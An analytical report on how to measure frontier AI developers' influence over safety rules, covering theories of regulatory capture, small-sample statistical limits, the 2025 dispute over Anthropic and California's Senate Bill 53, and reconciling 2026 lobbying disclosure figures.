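# Measuring frontier AI developers' influence over safety rules and standards

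## What influence over AI rules means, and when it counts as capture

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Any list would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and perhaps one or two others depending on the cutoff. Governments have begun to write safety rules for these companies' models, and the companies take part by lobbying legislators, answering consultations, testifying at hearings and sending engineers to technical committees. It is hard to establish how much they influence the rules, because nobody can observe what governments would have adopted without their involvement.

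The rules come from several kinds of place:

- Legislatures pass statutes, such as California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025.
- Agencies and other executive offices fill in the detail of statutes and set policies of their own, often after asking the public for comment.
- Standards committees, on which company engineers may sit, write technical specifications that a law can later point to.
- Codes of practice, such as the European one for general-purpose AI models, spell out how a firm can meet a legal duty.
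- Voluntary agreements are promises that firms make to a government without a statute behind them.

### Resources, access, agreement and influence

People who talk about corporate power over rules often confuse four things. A firm's resources are the money, staff and expertise it can put into politics. Access is contact with the people who write or decide a rule, whether or not that contact changes anything. Agreement is the match between a finished rule and what the firm said it wanted. Influence is a difference in the rule that would not exist if the firm had not acted. Tai (2019), in a law-review article, likewise says that industry influence entails a shift in policy, and that neither input into the process nor a close relationship with regulators is enough.

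The four form a chain. Money pays for lobbyists, lobbyists get meetings, and a meeting may lead to a changed sentence in a draft. But any step can fail to lead to the next, and a rule can match a firm's wishes even if the firm did nothing to influence it.

Anthropic's dealings with the US government in 2025 show how easily access or agreement can be mistaken for influence. In March the company responded to a White House request for ideas on a national AI plan. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reports that it asked for tighter controls on chip exports and government oversight of model testing related to national security. In December its head of national security submitted testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). Both are examples of access. Between the two, the administration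 published its AI Action Plan. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* states that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the March submission, including faster permits for data centres and energy. This is only partial agreement, because the same post lists strict export controls and transparency standards as work still to do. Whether Anthropic also influenced the plan depends on what the plan would have contained if the company had sent nothing. An administration keen on building data centres may have needed no prompting, and other companies may have asked for the same permits.

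The missing counterfactual is the rule that would have existed without the firm's action. Each indicator measures one point on the chain of influence, not the points after it.

| Link | What one can observe | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Spending on lobbying and campaigns, numbers of lobbyists | Whether anyone in government listened |
| Access | Meetings, committee seats, job moves between government and firms, consultation comments | Whether the contact changed a decision |
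| Agreement | The distance between the final text and the firm's stated wishes | Whether the text would have been the same anyway |
| Influence | Drafts, dates, letters and testimony that tie a change to a firm's action | Whether the change helped or harmed the public |

Influence can be benign. If a developer points out that a required safety test measures the wrong thing, and the agency fixes the test, the developer has influenced the rule for the better. "Capture" means harmful influence, and proving it takes much more evidence than proving influence alone.

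### What a claim of capture must show

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a volume by scholars from several disciplines, define capture tightly enough to test. It occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. The regulation may be a statute or the way an agency applies one. From this definition they derive three things that anyone who alleges capture ought to supply:

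1. a model of the public interest that is "defeasible", meaning that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that public interest and towards the industry;
3. action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Engstrom (2013) notes that the standard definition of capture requires a conception of the public interest, so every capture claim depends on a difficult counterfactual. In a ProMarket essay, Carpenter suggests using the aims a legislature wrote into a statute as a practical substitute for the public interest, and looking for departures from them that special interests caused. This works tolerably for an agency that applies an existing law, but not where firms are shaping the statute itself or where there is no statute, as with a voluntary agreement. Much AI rule-making is of those two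 sorts, so an analyst will often have to state and defend a view of what good regulation would look like.

The other two requirements rule out some popular shortcuts. One is to infer a law's purpose from its effects, as the economist George Stigler told researchers to do. His 1971 theory held that industries acquire regulation for their own gain. Carpenter and Moss reject this method, citing the economist Roger Noll's reply that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is practically certain to find some. Evidence of motive alone is not enough either, nor is a document that reveals only a hope. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to come to take the railroads' view. His letter is evidence that one interested observer predicted capture,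 not of what the commission later did, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture.

In his own chapter of the book, *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Carpenter argues that generations of researchers have found that agency decisions correlate with what industry wanted, but few could show that the correlation resulted from capture. The regulator might have been representing a constituency, or might have had sound reasons to give some features of firms more weight than others. The public and the industry might also have wanted the same thing, as they plausibly do when the question is whether a developer should protect its models from theft.

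*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the book, recounts two cases from other chapters that show how such explanations can overturn a familiar story. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast spectrum, and later writers took this as a gift to existing broadcasters who feared competition. Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the record and found that radio engineers, set manufacturers and amateurs had all opposed the expansion, while broadcasters were split and some were its strongest supporters. The second case concerns the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Shapiro's *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* describes the disaster as an abject failure to protect the public where regulated companies had considerable influence. Investigators documented bribes and improper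 gifts. Yet Christopher Carrigan found broad public support for the agency's priority of producing energy, so the agency was following its mandate when it rushed to open new areas to drilling.

Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss real cases because it requires intent. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline market until Congress abolished it, comes closest to meeting all three requirements, but even there they find the proof of industry action incomplete. James Kwak, another contributor, argues that regulators can also absorb an industry's outlook through shared identity, deference to status and personal acquaintance, without any plot by the industry. Carpenter and Moss count this "cultural capture" as capture only if firms set out to shape the climate of opinion for private gain. The difficulty is greater with frontier developers,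 several of which profess a public mission. A company that sincerely but wrongly believes a weak rule is good for everyone has not knowingly pushed against the public interest, but it may still have made the rule worse. It is therefore better to establish influence before arguing about capture.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, and weak when special interests have reduced the benefits of a rule that still does more good than harm. They suspect that weak capture is nearly everywhere. Finding that a developer has changed an AI safety rule in its favour therefore does not by itself justify scrapping the rule.

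### Influence and control

In *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2013), the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee defines capture as control of an agency's policy decisions by a group outside it. Influence is necessary for capture but not sufficient, because a group may win occasional concessions without controlling the agency's decisions. As Wallach sets out her test, the group must have sustained and disproportionate involvement in making the rules, and it must consistently influence their content. Where both hold, and the influence runs against what other political actors wanted, Yackee infers control. She applied the test to US Department of Transportation rules from 2002 to 2005 and concluded that business had captured the process.

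The test is attractive because a researcher can run it on public records without first deciding what the public interest is. Wallach considers this a flaw, because the data would look the same whether business had dominated the agency or simply had the better arguments. The objection seems right, and it means the test can only detect a pattern of dominance, which someone then has to explain.

When a frontier AI rule binds only five or six companies, those companies will supply much of the informed comment on it, whatever their intentions. They therefore almost pass the involvement part of the test by default, and the result then depends on showing consistent influence.

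### Stricter rules and weaker rules

Capture can make rules stricter as well as weaker. The mid-twentieth-century scholars who developed the theory worried about regulation that incumbents wanted because it kept competitors out. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture. Wallach gives the example of the tobacco company Philip Morris, which lobbied hard in the 2000s for regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He writes that it is easy to tell a story in which the company mainly wanted to make the market difficult for new competitors. The equivalent fear in AI is a licensing or audit regime that only the largest developers can afford.

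In corrosive capture, by contrast, firms make regulation less strict or less costly for themselves than the legislature intended or the public interest requires, through softer wording, narrower scope or weak enforcement. Carpenter and Moss believe that most public concern over capture in recent decades has been about this kind. One of its tools is preemption, in which a national rule overrides state rules. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two US banking regulators declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the national banks and thrifts they supervised, and put no comparable protection in their place.

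Measuring a rule's strictness therefore does not show who won. A tough AI law could be a defeat for the industry or a victory for the companies that can afford to comply. A rule's stability is also hard to interpret. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to US cotton-dust standards once they had complied, and he attributed this to compliance costs that now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking, or public support would explain the stability equally well.

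### The charge against Anthropic

Both directions come up in arguments about AI. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) also records his claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". In the terms above, this is a charge of entry-barrier capture. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had called AI a "real and mysterious creature".

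The dispute seems to have grown out of Senate Bill 53, which imposes transparency requirements on AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic had backed a state law only because Congress had failed to act, that it would prefer a single federal standard, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole ecosystem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) on 21 October. He wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics", and stressed how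 much the company and the administration agreed on. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

The accusation is weak when judged by Carpenter and Moss's three requirements. Anthropic did act, since it openly endorsed the bill. But Sacks asserts harm to startups without otherwise explaining in his post why a transparency law is against the public interest, and the endorsement does not show that the law would have failed or read differently without it. The thresholds Clark described are evidence against a plan to crush small firms, but the law could still give Anthropic an advantage over a mid-sized rival that grows past them.

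A similar dispute broke out in July 2026 over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Critics accused Anthropic of quietly lobbying for restrictions that would hamper Chinese competitors, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*. Amodei denied ever seeking a ban. Capital Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei denies call to ban open weight models* reports that he wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. A rule can be neutral in its wording and still burden one kind of developer more than another, so the critics' suspicion and Amodei's denial could both be accurate.

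Other critics make the reverse accusation, that AI companies use their money and contacts to weaken or delay the rules. *Trump Administration Deregulatory Push Risks Corporate Capture*, from the US watchdog group POGO, argues more generally that disproportionate corporate representation in rule-making amplifies well-resourced interests and marginalises groups with little capacity to take part. This accusation needs the same proof. OpenAI's lukewarm words about Senate Bill 53 are not evidence that it diluted the bill. A single federal standard, which Clark also called for, would be corrosive if it were weaker than the state laws it replaced and the reverse if it were stronger, so judging such a call requires reading the text of the proposed rule.

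Accusations of capture are poor evidence of it. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, asked interest groups involved in 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents whether the process had been captured. They disagreed about the same rules even though she had given them all the same definition of capture. Groups that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to see capture.

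### Why regulators need the firms

Regulators depend on industry participation, so it is not suspect in itself. Tai (2025) points out that much of the information agencies use to make policy comes from firms, because firms have private knowledge of their own production processes and of what a proposed rule would cost. Under US chemicals law, for instance, companies supply the tests of new substances. AI developers similarly know how they trained a model, what their internal tests found, and which safeguards they tried and dropped. An agency that refused to talk to them would have to write its rules without much of this information.

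*Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai 2016) uses a formal model to study the consequences of capture, which it defines as a shift in a regulator's preferences that an industry brings about by spending resources. Some of this effort only shifts the regulator's preferences, but some also produces information that reduces uncertainty about policy and so improves the rule. The industry produces this information partly because it hopes to move the regulator, so a regulator whom nobody could sway would learn less. In the model, the political superior who appoints the regulator does best by choosing someone who starts out more opposed to the industry than the superior is, but whom informative lobbying can bring round.

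That argument for tolerating some influence assumes that firms have accurate information to share. In a related model in Carpenter and Moss's volume, Nolan McCarty finds that firms in complex fields earn "expertise rents", favourable treatment they receive because they know more than their regulator. Wallach objects that McCarty assumes the firms fully understand the social costs of their behaviour. That assumption looks especially doubtful for frontier AI, where companies publicly disagree over matters as basic as whether releasing a model's weights makes safeguards easier to develop. A regulator who relies on these companies for information will receive some guesses along with what they know.

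## What a small number of firms does to a measure

Economists who study business influence face the same missing counterfactual in every industry. They usually address it by comparing the performance of many firms with different political ties. *State Capture Analysis* (Fiebelkorn 2019), a World Bank guide to such studies, lists the data they need: who has ties to which officials, how a favour could reach a firm, and how firms with and without ties perform. A study might compare how much firms with a politician on the board borrow from public banks with how much similar firms without one borrow, using the unconnected firms as the counterfactual. The outcome can also be sales, public contracts or, in share-price event studies, market value.

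Most of the studies Fiebelkorn reviews find that connected firms do better. Most also code connection as yes or no, which ignores differences between ties. This design needs many connected and many unconnected firms, but frontier AI has only five or six firms in total.

### Twenty groupings

Suppose there are six developers, and three of them employ a former senior official. Once a rule is final, an analyst counts how many of each firm's requested changes it contains, which is a crude measure of preference attainment. The connected firms score 9, 8 and 7, an average of 8, and the others score 6, 4 and 2, an average of 4. The analyst then needs to determine whether a gap that large could arise by chance.

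The analyst can answer this with an exact permutation test, which keeps the scores fixed and treats each possible set of three firms in turn as the connected set. There are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 such sets. The one-sided p-value is the share of those 20 sets that produce a lead at least as large as the one observed for the firms that are actually connected. Only the real grouping produces a lead of 4, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

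With three connected firms and three others, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, and it would still be 0.05 if the connected firms had scored 900 each. The connected firms have to take all of the top three places to reach the conventional 5% threshold. If one pair of firms swapped places, so that the connected firms had 9, 8 and 6 and the others 7, 4 and 2, two of the 20 possible groupings would do at least as well and the p-value would double to 0.10.

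With five firms, two of them connected, there are 5!/(2! × 3!) = 10 groupings, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) points out that with fewer than 20 groupings, a test at the 5% level has zero power, meaning it can't detect an effect of any size. A two-sided test, which also allows for connections that backfire, doubles the p-value.

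| Firms | Connected | Possible groupings | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 2 | 15 | 0.067 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 12 | 6 | 924 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The p-value also depends on the formula, so it is worth checking which one an analyst used. A common variant leaves out the real grouping and divides by the 19 alternatives. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, describes both versions and warns that they can differ noticeably when there are few alternatives. In the example above, the variant gives a p-value of exactly zero, which is not credible.

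Even the 0.05 holds only if any three of the six firms were equally likely to be the connected ones. Firms don't hire former officials at random. A company might hire them because it is large or already in trouble with a regulator, and either could affect how it fares. *Cluster-Robust Inference* says that permutation tests are not exact when treatment was not random or when the treated units differ systematically from the rest. *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) adjusts the test for units that vary by different amounts, but the adjusted test performs well only with at least four treated units and a similar number of controls, or about eight firms, which is more than the sector has.

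Adding smaller AI companies to the sample, so that five frontier developers are compared with a hundred start-ups, doesn't help much. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated data in which the treatment had no effect, with 100 untreated units. A standard test at the 5% level should give a false positive 5% of the time. With five treated units it did so 15% of the time, and with one treated unit 84%. The standard formula estimates the random variation in each group from that group alone, and a single firm has no variation to measure, so the formula treats its score as almost free of noise. Using the start-ups' variation for both groups fixes this only if frontier developers and start-ups vary to the same degree, which seems unlikely here.

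A statistical test still has a purpose when the six firms are the whole sector, because complete records don't show how the three connected firms would have scored without their former officials. They might have had the top three scores anyway. A p-value of 0.10 from five firms is also no evidence that influence was absent, because 0.10 is the smallest value the test could have produced.

### Problems that better arithmetic would not solve

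The comparison assumes that influence shows up as a difference between firms. *Beyond Political Connections* (Francis and Kubinec, 2022), a World Bank working paper, draws on the economist Mancur Olson's distinction between selective goods, such as a permit or a cheap loan for one company, and collective goods, which benefit a whole group. Much of what developers want from safety rules is collective. A later deadline or a narrower definition of a reportable incident helps every company the rule covers, including those that did nothing to get it. If lobbying by the connected firms had won three extra changes that all six firms wanted, every score in the example would rise by 3 and the gap would still be 4, so the comparison would miss the effect of that lobbying.

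With so few firms, one company's change of strategy can also look like a trend. If five firms each spend $2 million a year on lobbying and one doubles its budget to deal with a copyright dispute, the sector total rises by 20%. Among 500 firms of equal size, the same decision would add 0.2%. The Revolving Door Index, which scores how unevenly former and future officials are spread across a sector's firms, can also change sharply when one firm makes a few hires. Deciding which firms belong in the sector matters just as much, since dropping one borderline company cuts the number of groupings in the permutation test from 20 to 10. A simple check is to recompute the measure with each firm left out in turn.

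Events that affect all the firms at once can also change a series. Francisco Beneke Avila, writing in ProMarket, reports a substantial increase in 2025 in meetings between top European Commission officials and Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. He treats such an imbalance as a preliminary indicator of capture. But the Commission was then implementing the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act and discussing sweeping changes to its other digital rules, so it would probably have met these companies more often regardless of what they did. He concedes that officials may consult a small group simply because its members have information nobody else can offer. In frontier AI, that group could include most of the sector.

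The permutation test in *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* requires the units to be independent. Five or six companies can easily read each other's submissions and copy what works, and they may share trade bodies. If the three connected firms in the example all act through one association while the other three act alone, there are only four independent actors, one of them connected. Four groupings are then possible, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.25. Beneke Avila notes that firms in the European Union increasingly lobby separately from business associations, which makes it easier to see who asked for what but doesn't make the firms independent.

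Finally, the firms want different things. Anthropic backed California's Senate Bill 53, while OpenAI said only that it could accept it. If one developer spends $1 million supporting a bill and another spends $1 million opposing it, the sector total is $2 million, the same as if both had been on one side. Legislative outcomes are just as ambiguous. Francis and Kubinec start from a model by the economist Gary Becker in which one group's pressure offsets another's. A draft that never changed may therefore mean that nobody had any influence, or that two influential firms offset each other.

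### The World Bank's model of firm influence

Francis and Kubinec made one of the more ambitious attempts to measure influence directly. They define it as a firm's ability to obtain beneficial regulatory decisions, and treat it as a hidden quantity that leaves traces in several kinds of behaviour. Their data come from surveys of 27,613 firms in 41 economies, mainly in Europe, Central Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, which the World Bank and two European development banks ran between 2018 and early 2020. They use seven items:

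- whether an owner, top manager or board member has ever held political office;
- the share of the firm that the state owns;
- membership of a business association;
- how useful the firm finds that association's lobbying;
- whether firms like it generally have to pay bribes to get things done;
- whether an official asked for a bribe in a specific transaction;
- the number of workers.

The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it infers a pupil's ability from right and wrong answers. For a yes-or-no item, the probability that firm *i* answers yes to item *j* is g(γⱼΘᵢ − βⱼ), where the function g turns the expression in parentheses into a probability. Θᵢ is the firm's influence, and βⱼ sets how common a yes is overall. γⱼ, the discrimination parameter, measures how sharply the item separates influential firms from the rest. A negative γⱼ means influential firms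 are less likely to say yes. Because firms may not want to disclose bribes or political connections, a second set of equations models which questions they skip.

Such a model has many equally good solutions unless it is constrained, so Francis and Kubinec fix γ at 1 for political office. They therefore assume, rather than find, that political connections indicate influence. The signs of the other six items are estimated from the data. Association membership indicated influence even more strongly than political office. Given a firm's other answers, bribes, state ownership, size and a high opinion of the association's lobbying all indicated less influence. Larger firms still scored higher on average. The negative weight on size means that, among otherwise similar firms, an influential one does not need to be as large.

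On a scale from 0 to 100, the median firm scored 28.3 and the top tenth scored above 66. Scores tended to be higher in poorly governed economies, but they varied more within an economy where governance was better. Francis and Kubinec attribute this to the higher cost of gaining influence in open political systems, which only a few firms can bear. Within economies, firms that scored one standard deviation higher were about two percentage points more likely to have fewer than 20 competitors. They also tended to have higher sales and lower labour costs relative to sales. Francis and Kubinec call these comparisons "surely endogenous", because a firm's success may just as easily be the cause of its influence as the result. None of the seven items records a regulatory decision. The score combines signs of resources and access, so it measures influence only if one accepts the assumption about connections.

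Doing the same for frontier developers would be hard. The model estimates each item's weight from how answers vary together across firms. With five firms and seven items, there would be only 35 answers from which to estimate about 18 numbers: five influence scores, seven values of β and six free values of γ. If all five firms belonged to a business association, that item would not help tell them apart.

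Even with their large sample, Francis and Kubinec decided against estimating a separate baseline for each firm, because the results would have been unstable and highly dependent on the prior (the starting assumptions in a Bayesian model). Instead, they tied each firm's score to other survey information about it. With five firms, the prior would largely determine the scores, so the ranking would be close to the one the analyst had assumed.

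Advice on sample size supports the same conclusion. Ikeda (2026), in *A Monte Carlo simulation study of sample size requirements*, tested a closely related model and found that precise discrimination estimates need about 1,000 respondents or more. Around 500 can be enough to estimate the hidden scores if there are at least 30 items. *Item response theory modelling of the trait emotional intelligence questionnaire-short form*, a study of a psychological test, notes that some researchers accept 200 or fewer under certain conditions, but none of those it cites suggests as few as five.

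The weights from the World Bank survey may not carry over to OpenAI or Google, because the average firm in that survey has about 15 workers and may well gain influence by quite different means. The model also assumes that firms' answers are independent of each other after controlling for country and firm characteristics. Francis and Kubinec defend this assumption on the grounds that the survey was confidential and no firm saw another's answers. That defense doesn't apply to a handful of close rivals whose lobbying is public.

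### Ways to get more cases

The number of frontier developers is fixed, but an analyst can count other units, such as provisions of a bill, meetings or successive drafts. Fifty provisions can be grouped in far more ways than five firms, and the analyst can test whether the provisions a firm objected to changed more often than those it ignored. This assumes that the provisions are comparable, that the outcome for one reveals little about the outcome for another, and that the firm didn't simply object where it expected to succeed.

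The provisions of a single bill are related, so 50 of them provide less evidence than 50 independent cases. The same sponsor drafted them, the same committee traded one for another, and changing a definition in the first clause can alter a dozen later ones. When estimating the share of provisions that went a firm's way, an analyst can account for this with a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of cases, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With 50 provisions and a correlation of 0.2, the bill provides about as much information as 4.6 independent cases, so counting provisions separately adds few cases. Comparing provisions within the bill cancels out whatever affected all of them equally, such as a friendly sponsor, but not the effects of trades and linked definitions. Meetings are also not independent when one leads to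 another, and neither are successive drafts, because each keeps most of the text of the one before.

Comparing jurisdictions is better in principle, since a US state where a developer lobbied hard can be compared with states where it did not, but the number of states is still small. In simulations with eight states, where one state adopts a policy at each of two dates, *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026) counts 56 possible assignments for testing the overall effect, 14 for the effect in a particular state, and 7 for the effect in a particular state in the early period. The smallest possible p-values are therefore about 0.02, 0.07 and 0.14, so a study of eight states might detect an average effect of lobbying without showing where it occurred. Alvarez and colleagues explain that such comparisons generally assume that treated places vary in the same way as untreated ones, and often need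 many untreated places. Legislatures that borrow each other's bills and companies that lobby in several states at once weaken the comparison further.

Comparisons over time don't need similar places, but they assume that the series would otherwise have continued as before, and they typically need many earlier periods. If an analyst ranks the quarter in which a firm starts a campaign against all earlier quarters, it takes 19 earlier quarters to reach a p-value of 0.05. For a campaign in late 2026, that means going back to early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when the companies, the models and the politics were all different. One stable process is unlikely to have produced the whole series.

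When several methods seem reasonable, Alvarez and colleagues suggest reporting the p-value from each. Using the largest p-value is safe as long as at least one method is valid, but it may make real effects harder to find.

The remaining option is to study one case closely instead of averaging across many. Process tracing tests a causal claim against drafts, dates, letters and testimony, and can establish that a particular sentence came from a particular firm even if there is only one firm. It assumes that the important records exist and that the analyst can get them, including any that would point to another cause. Some transparency laws require a "legislative footprint", in which policymakers record who tried to influence a policy and in which direction. An analyst can compare the requests recorded there with the first draft and the final text. Beneke Avila considers such records useful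 evidence where they exist, and suggests requesting firms' internal documents on the policy where they don't. One case gives little evidence of how often firms have such influence, and the cases with good records may be unusual.

For frontier AI, close study of single cases therefore seems to be the best source of evidence about cause. Counts of firms, meetings or money can help researchers choose which cases to study.

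### Questions to ask of any indicator

1. Does it measure resources, access, agreement or influence, and does the claim resting on it go further than that?
2. What else could make it rise or fall, such as a busier legislative agenda or a dispute unrelated to safety?
3. What stands in for the rule that would have existed without the firm's action?
4. Would it register a change that benefited every firm equally?
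5. How many independent cases are there, once firms that act together and provisions that move together count as one?
6. Does the result survive leaving out any single firm?
7. Did the firms in the total want the same thing?
8. What result would have counted against the claim, and could the data have produced it?

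## Reading lobbying and political spending records

Lobbying reports measure the resources a company puts into lobbying, which are the first step from money to influence. US law requires registered companies to file these reports every quarter, and anyone can download them. For July to September 2026, the chip designer Nvidia reported about $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae (2026). However, published totals for these three companies in that quarter differ by $1.7 million.

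### Who registers and what they report

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers contacts with Congress and with senior officials in the executive branch. It defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one such contact for an employer or client and, over three months, spends at least 20% of their work time for that employer or client on lobbying. A company that employs a lobbyist must register once its lobbying expenses pass $16,000 in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500. These thresholds date from January 2025 and rise with inflation every four years. A policy director who spends 15% of her time lobbying Congress doesn't count as a lobbyist, so the company's lobbying reports need not name her.

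Companies have 20 days after the end of each quarter to file a lobbying report. They give one figure for expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and fill in a page for each general issue area. Each page lists the bills and subjects they lobbied on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and their lobbyists, with any earlier government posts. The form doesn't break down spending by subject. Oracle's 18-page *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), for the last quarter of 2025, gives a single expense figure of $2,320,000.

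To turn these reports into a series, an analyst can take the following steps:

1. Find every entity that files for the company. Alphabet, for example, files through several subsidiaries, as Fortune (2026) notes.
2. Use the company's own expense figure and leave out the income that its outside lobbying firms report.
3. Keep only the latest version of each report. The data vendor Quiver Quantitative lists one Nvidia filing of $1.46 million for the last quarter of 2025 and another of $1.44 million. One probably amends the other, and adding them would double the quarter.
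4. Record which accounting method the company ticked.
5. Read the listed subjects and code them by hand.

The second step matters because, under official guidance, companies should report everything they spend on lobbying, including payments to outside firms that file their own reports. A company's fee to a lobbying firm therefore appears twice, as the company's expense and as the firm's income.

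A company without lobbyists of its own files no reports, so the only record of its lobbying spending is the income its outside firms report. Nvidia seems to have been in that position until its own registration took effect in March 2025. Its lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Some of that increase may be the cost of staff who already did policy work but had not crossed the threshold for registration.

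The companies' own figures for 2026, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| Company | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.29 | 1.25 | 2.15 | 4.69 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 5.64 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| All three | 3.87 | 4.42 | 5.79 | 14.08 |

The first-quarter amounts for Nvidia (2026) and Anthropic (2026) come from their filings, and OpenAI's comes from Fortune. The second-quarter amounts come from *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026). They are consistent with Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), which reports that Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of the year, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025.

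PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, but this is probably the company's 2024 total, mislabeled. Fortune gives $560,000 for the first quarter of 2025, which would leave $1.24 million for the second. However, UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not spend more than $1 million in any quarter until 2026. PowerMap (2026) puts OpenAI's 2024 spending at $1.76 million, and Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* describes just under $3 million in 2025 as a rise of roughly 70%, which implies a similar total for 2024.

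A year later, PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) made another faulty comparison. It compared the $2.22 million OpenAI spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026 with "the same period in 2022", before the company had begun to lobby. The year should presumably be 2025, in which case OpenAI nearly doubled its spending in one year.

### The missing $1.7 million

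*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives the $7.5 million total. The three companies' own figures for the quarter add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from the tax code while Anthropic and OpenAI use the one in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. That can't explain the gap, because the choice of method affects what a company counts before it files and doesn't change the sum of the filed figures.

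POGO more likely added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported, and its figures allow a rough check. POGO found that spending rose by 23% from the second quarter to the third, so its second-quarter total must have been about $6.1 million. The companies' own figures for that quarter come to $4.42 million. POGO's total is therefore higher by about $1.68 million in the second quarter and $1.71 million in the third. The companies' own spending rose by 31% between those quarters, but the difference barely changed, as one would expect if it consisted of monthly retainers.

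The numbers for Nvidia also fit this explanation. Infobae reports that Nvidia spent $6.04 million in the first nine months of 2026, which is $1.35 million more than the company's own reports show, or an average of $0.45 million more per quarter. Infobae also reports that Nvidia's spending grew by 53.5% from the second quarter to the third, while the company's own figures show growth of 72%. Adding $0.43 million to the company's figure for each of those quarters lowers the growth rate from 72% to 53.5%.

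Outside firms do report income from these companies. The unofficial database Congress.wiki lists $240,000 over four filings from the Aquia Group in its entry on Anthropic, and $320,000 over four filings from The Nickles Group in its entry on Nvidia. Those fees explain only a small part of the gap between the $7.5 million and $5.79 million totals, so several other firms' fees would have to make up the rest. If the higher total does count outside firms' fees twice, which is only an inference from the arithmetic, $5.79 million is the better total.

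The same problem may affect older figures. For the third quarter of 2025, the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) gives Anthropic's spending as $1.18 million, while the tracking service Legis1 gives $1.01 million for in-house lobbying. Comparing a quarter from one source with a quarter from the other would create a rise or fall that never happened.

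Accounting methods matter when comparing companies. Nvidia uses what the form calls Method C, which counts the lobbying expenses that the tax code bars a firm from deducting. These include work on state legislation and appeals to the general public, but the method covers fewer executive-branch officials than the one Anthropic and OpenAI use. Nvidia's $2.15 million may therefore include state lobbying that Anthropic would leave out of its $2.11 million, so the $40,000 difference doesn't establish which company spent more on federal lobbying.

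### Finding AI safety in the filings

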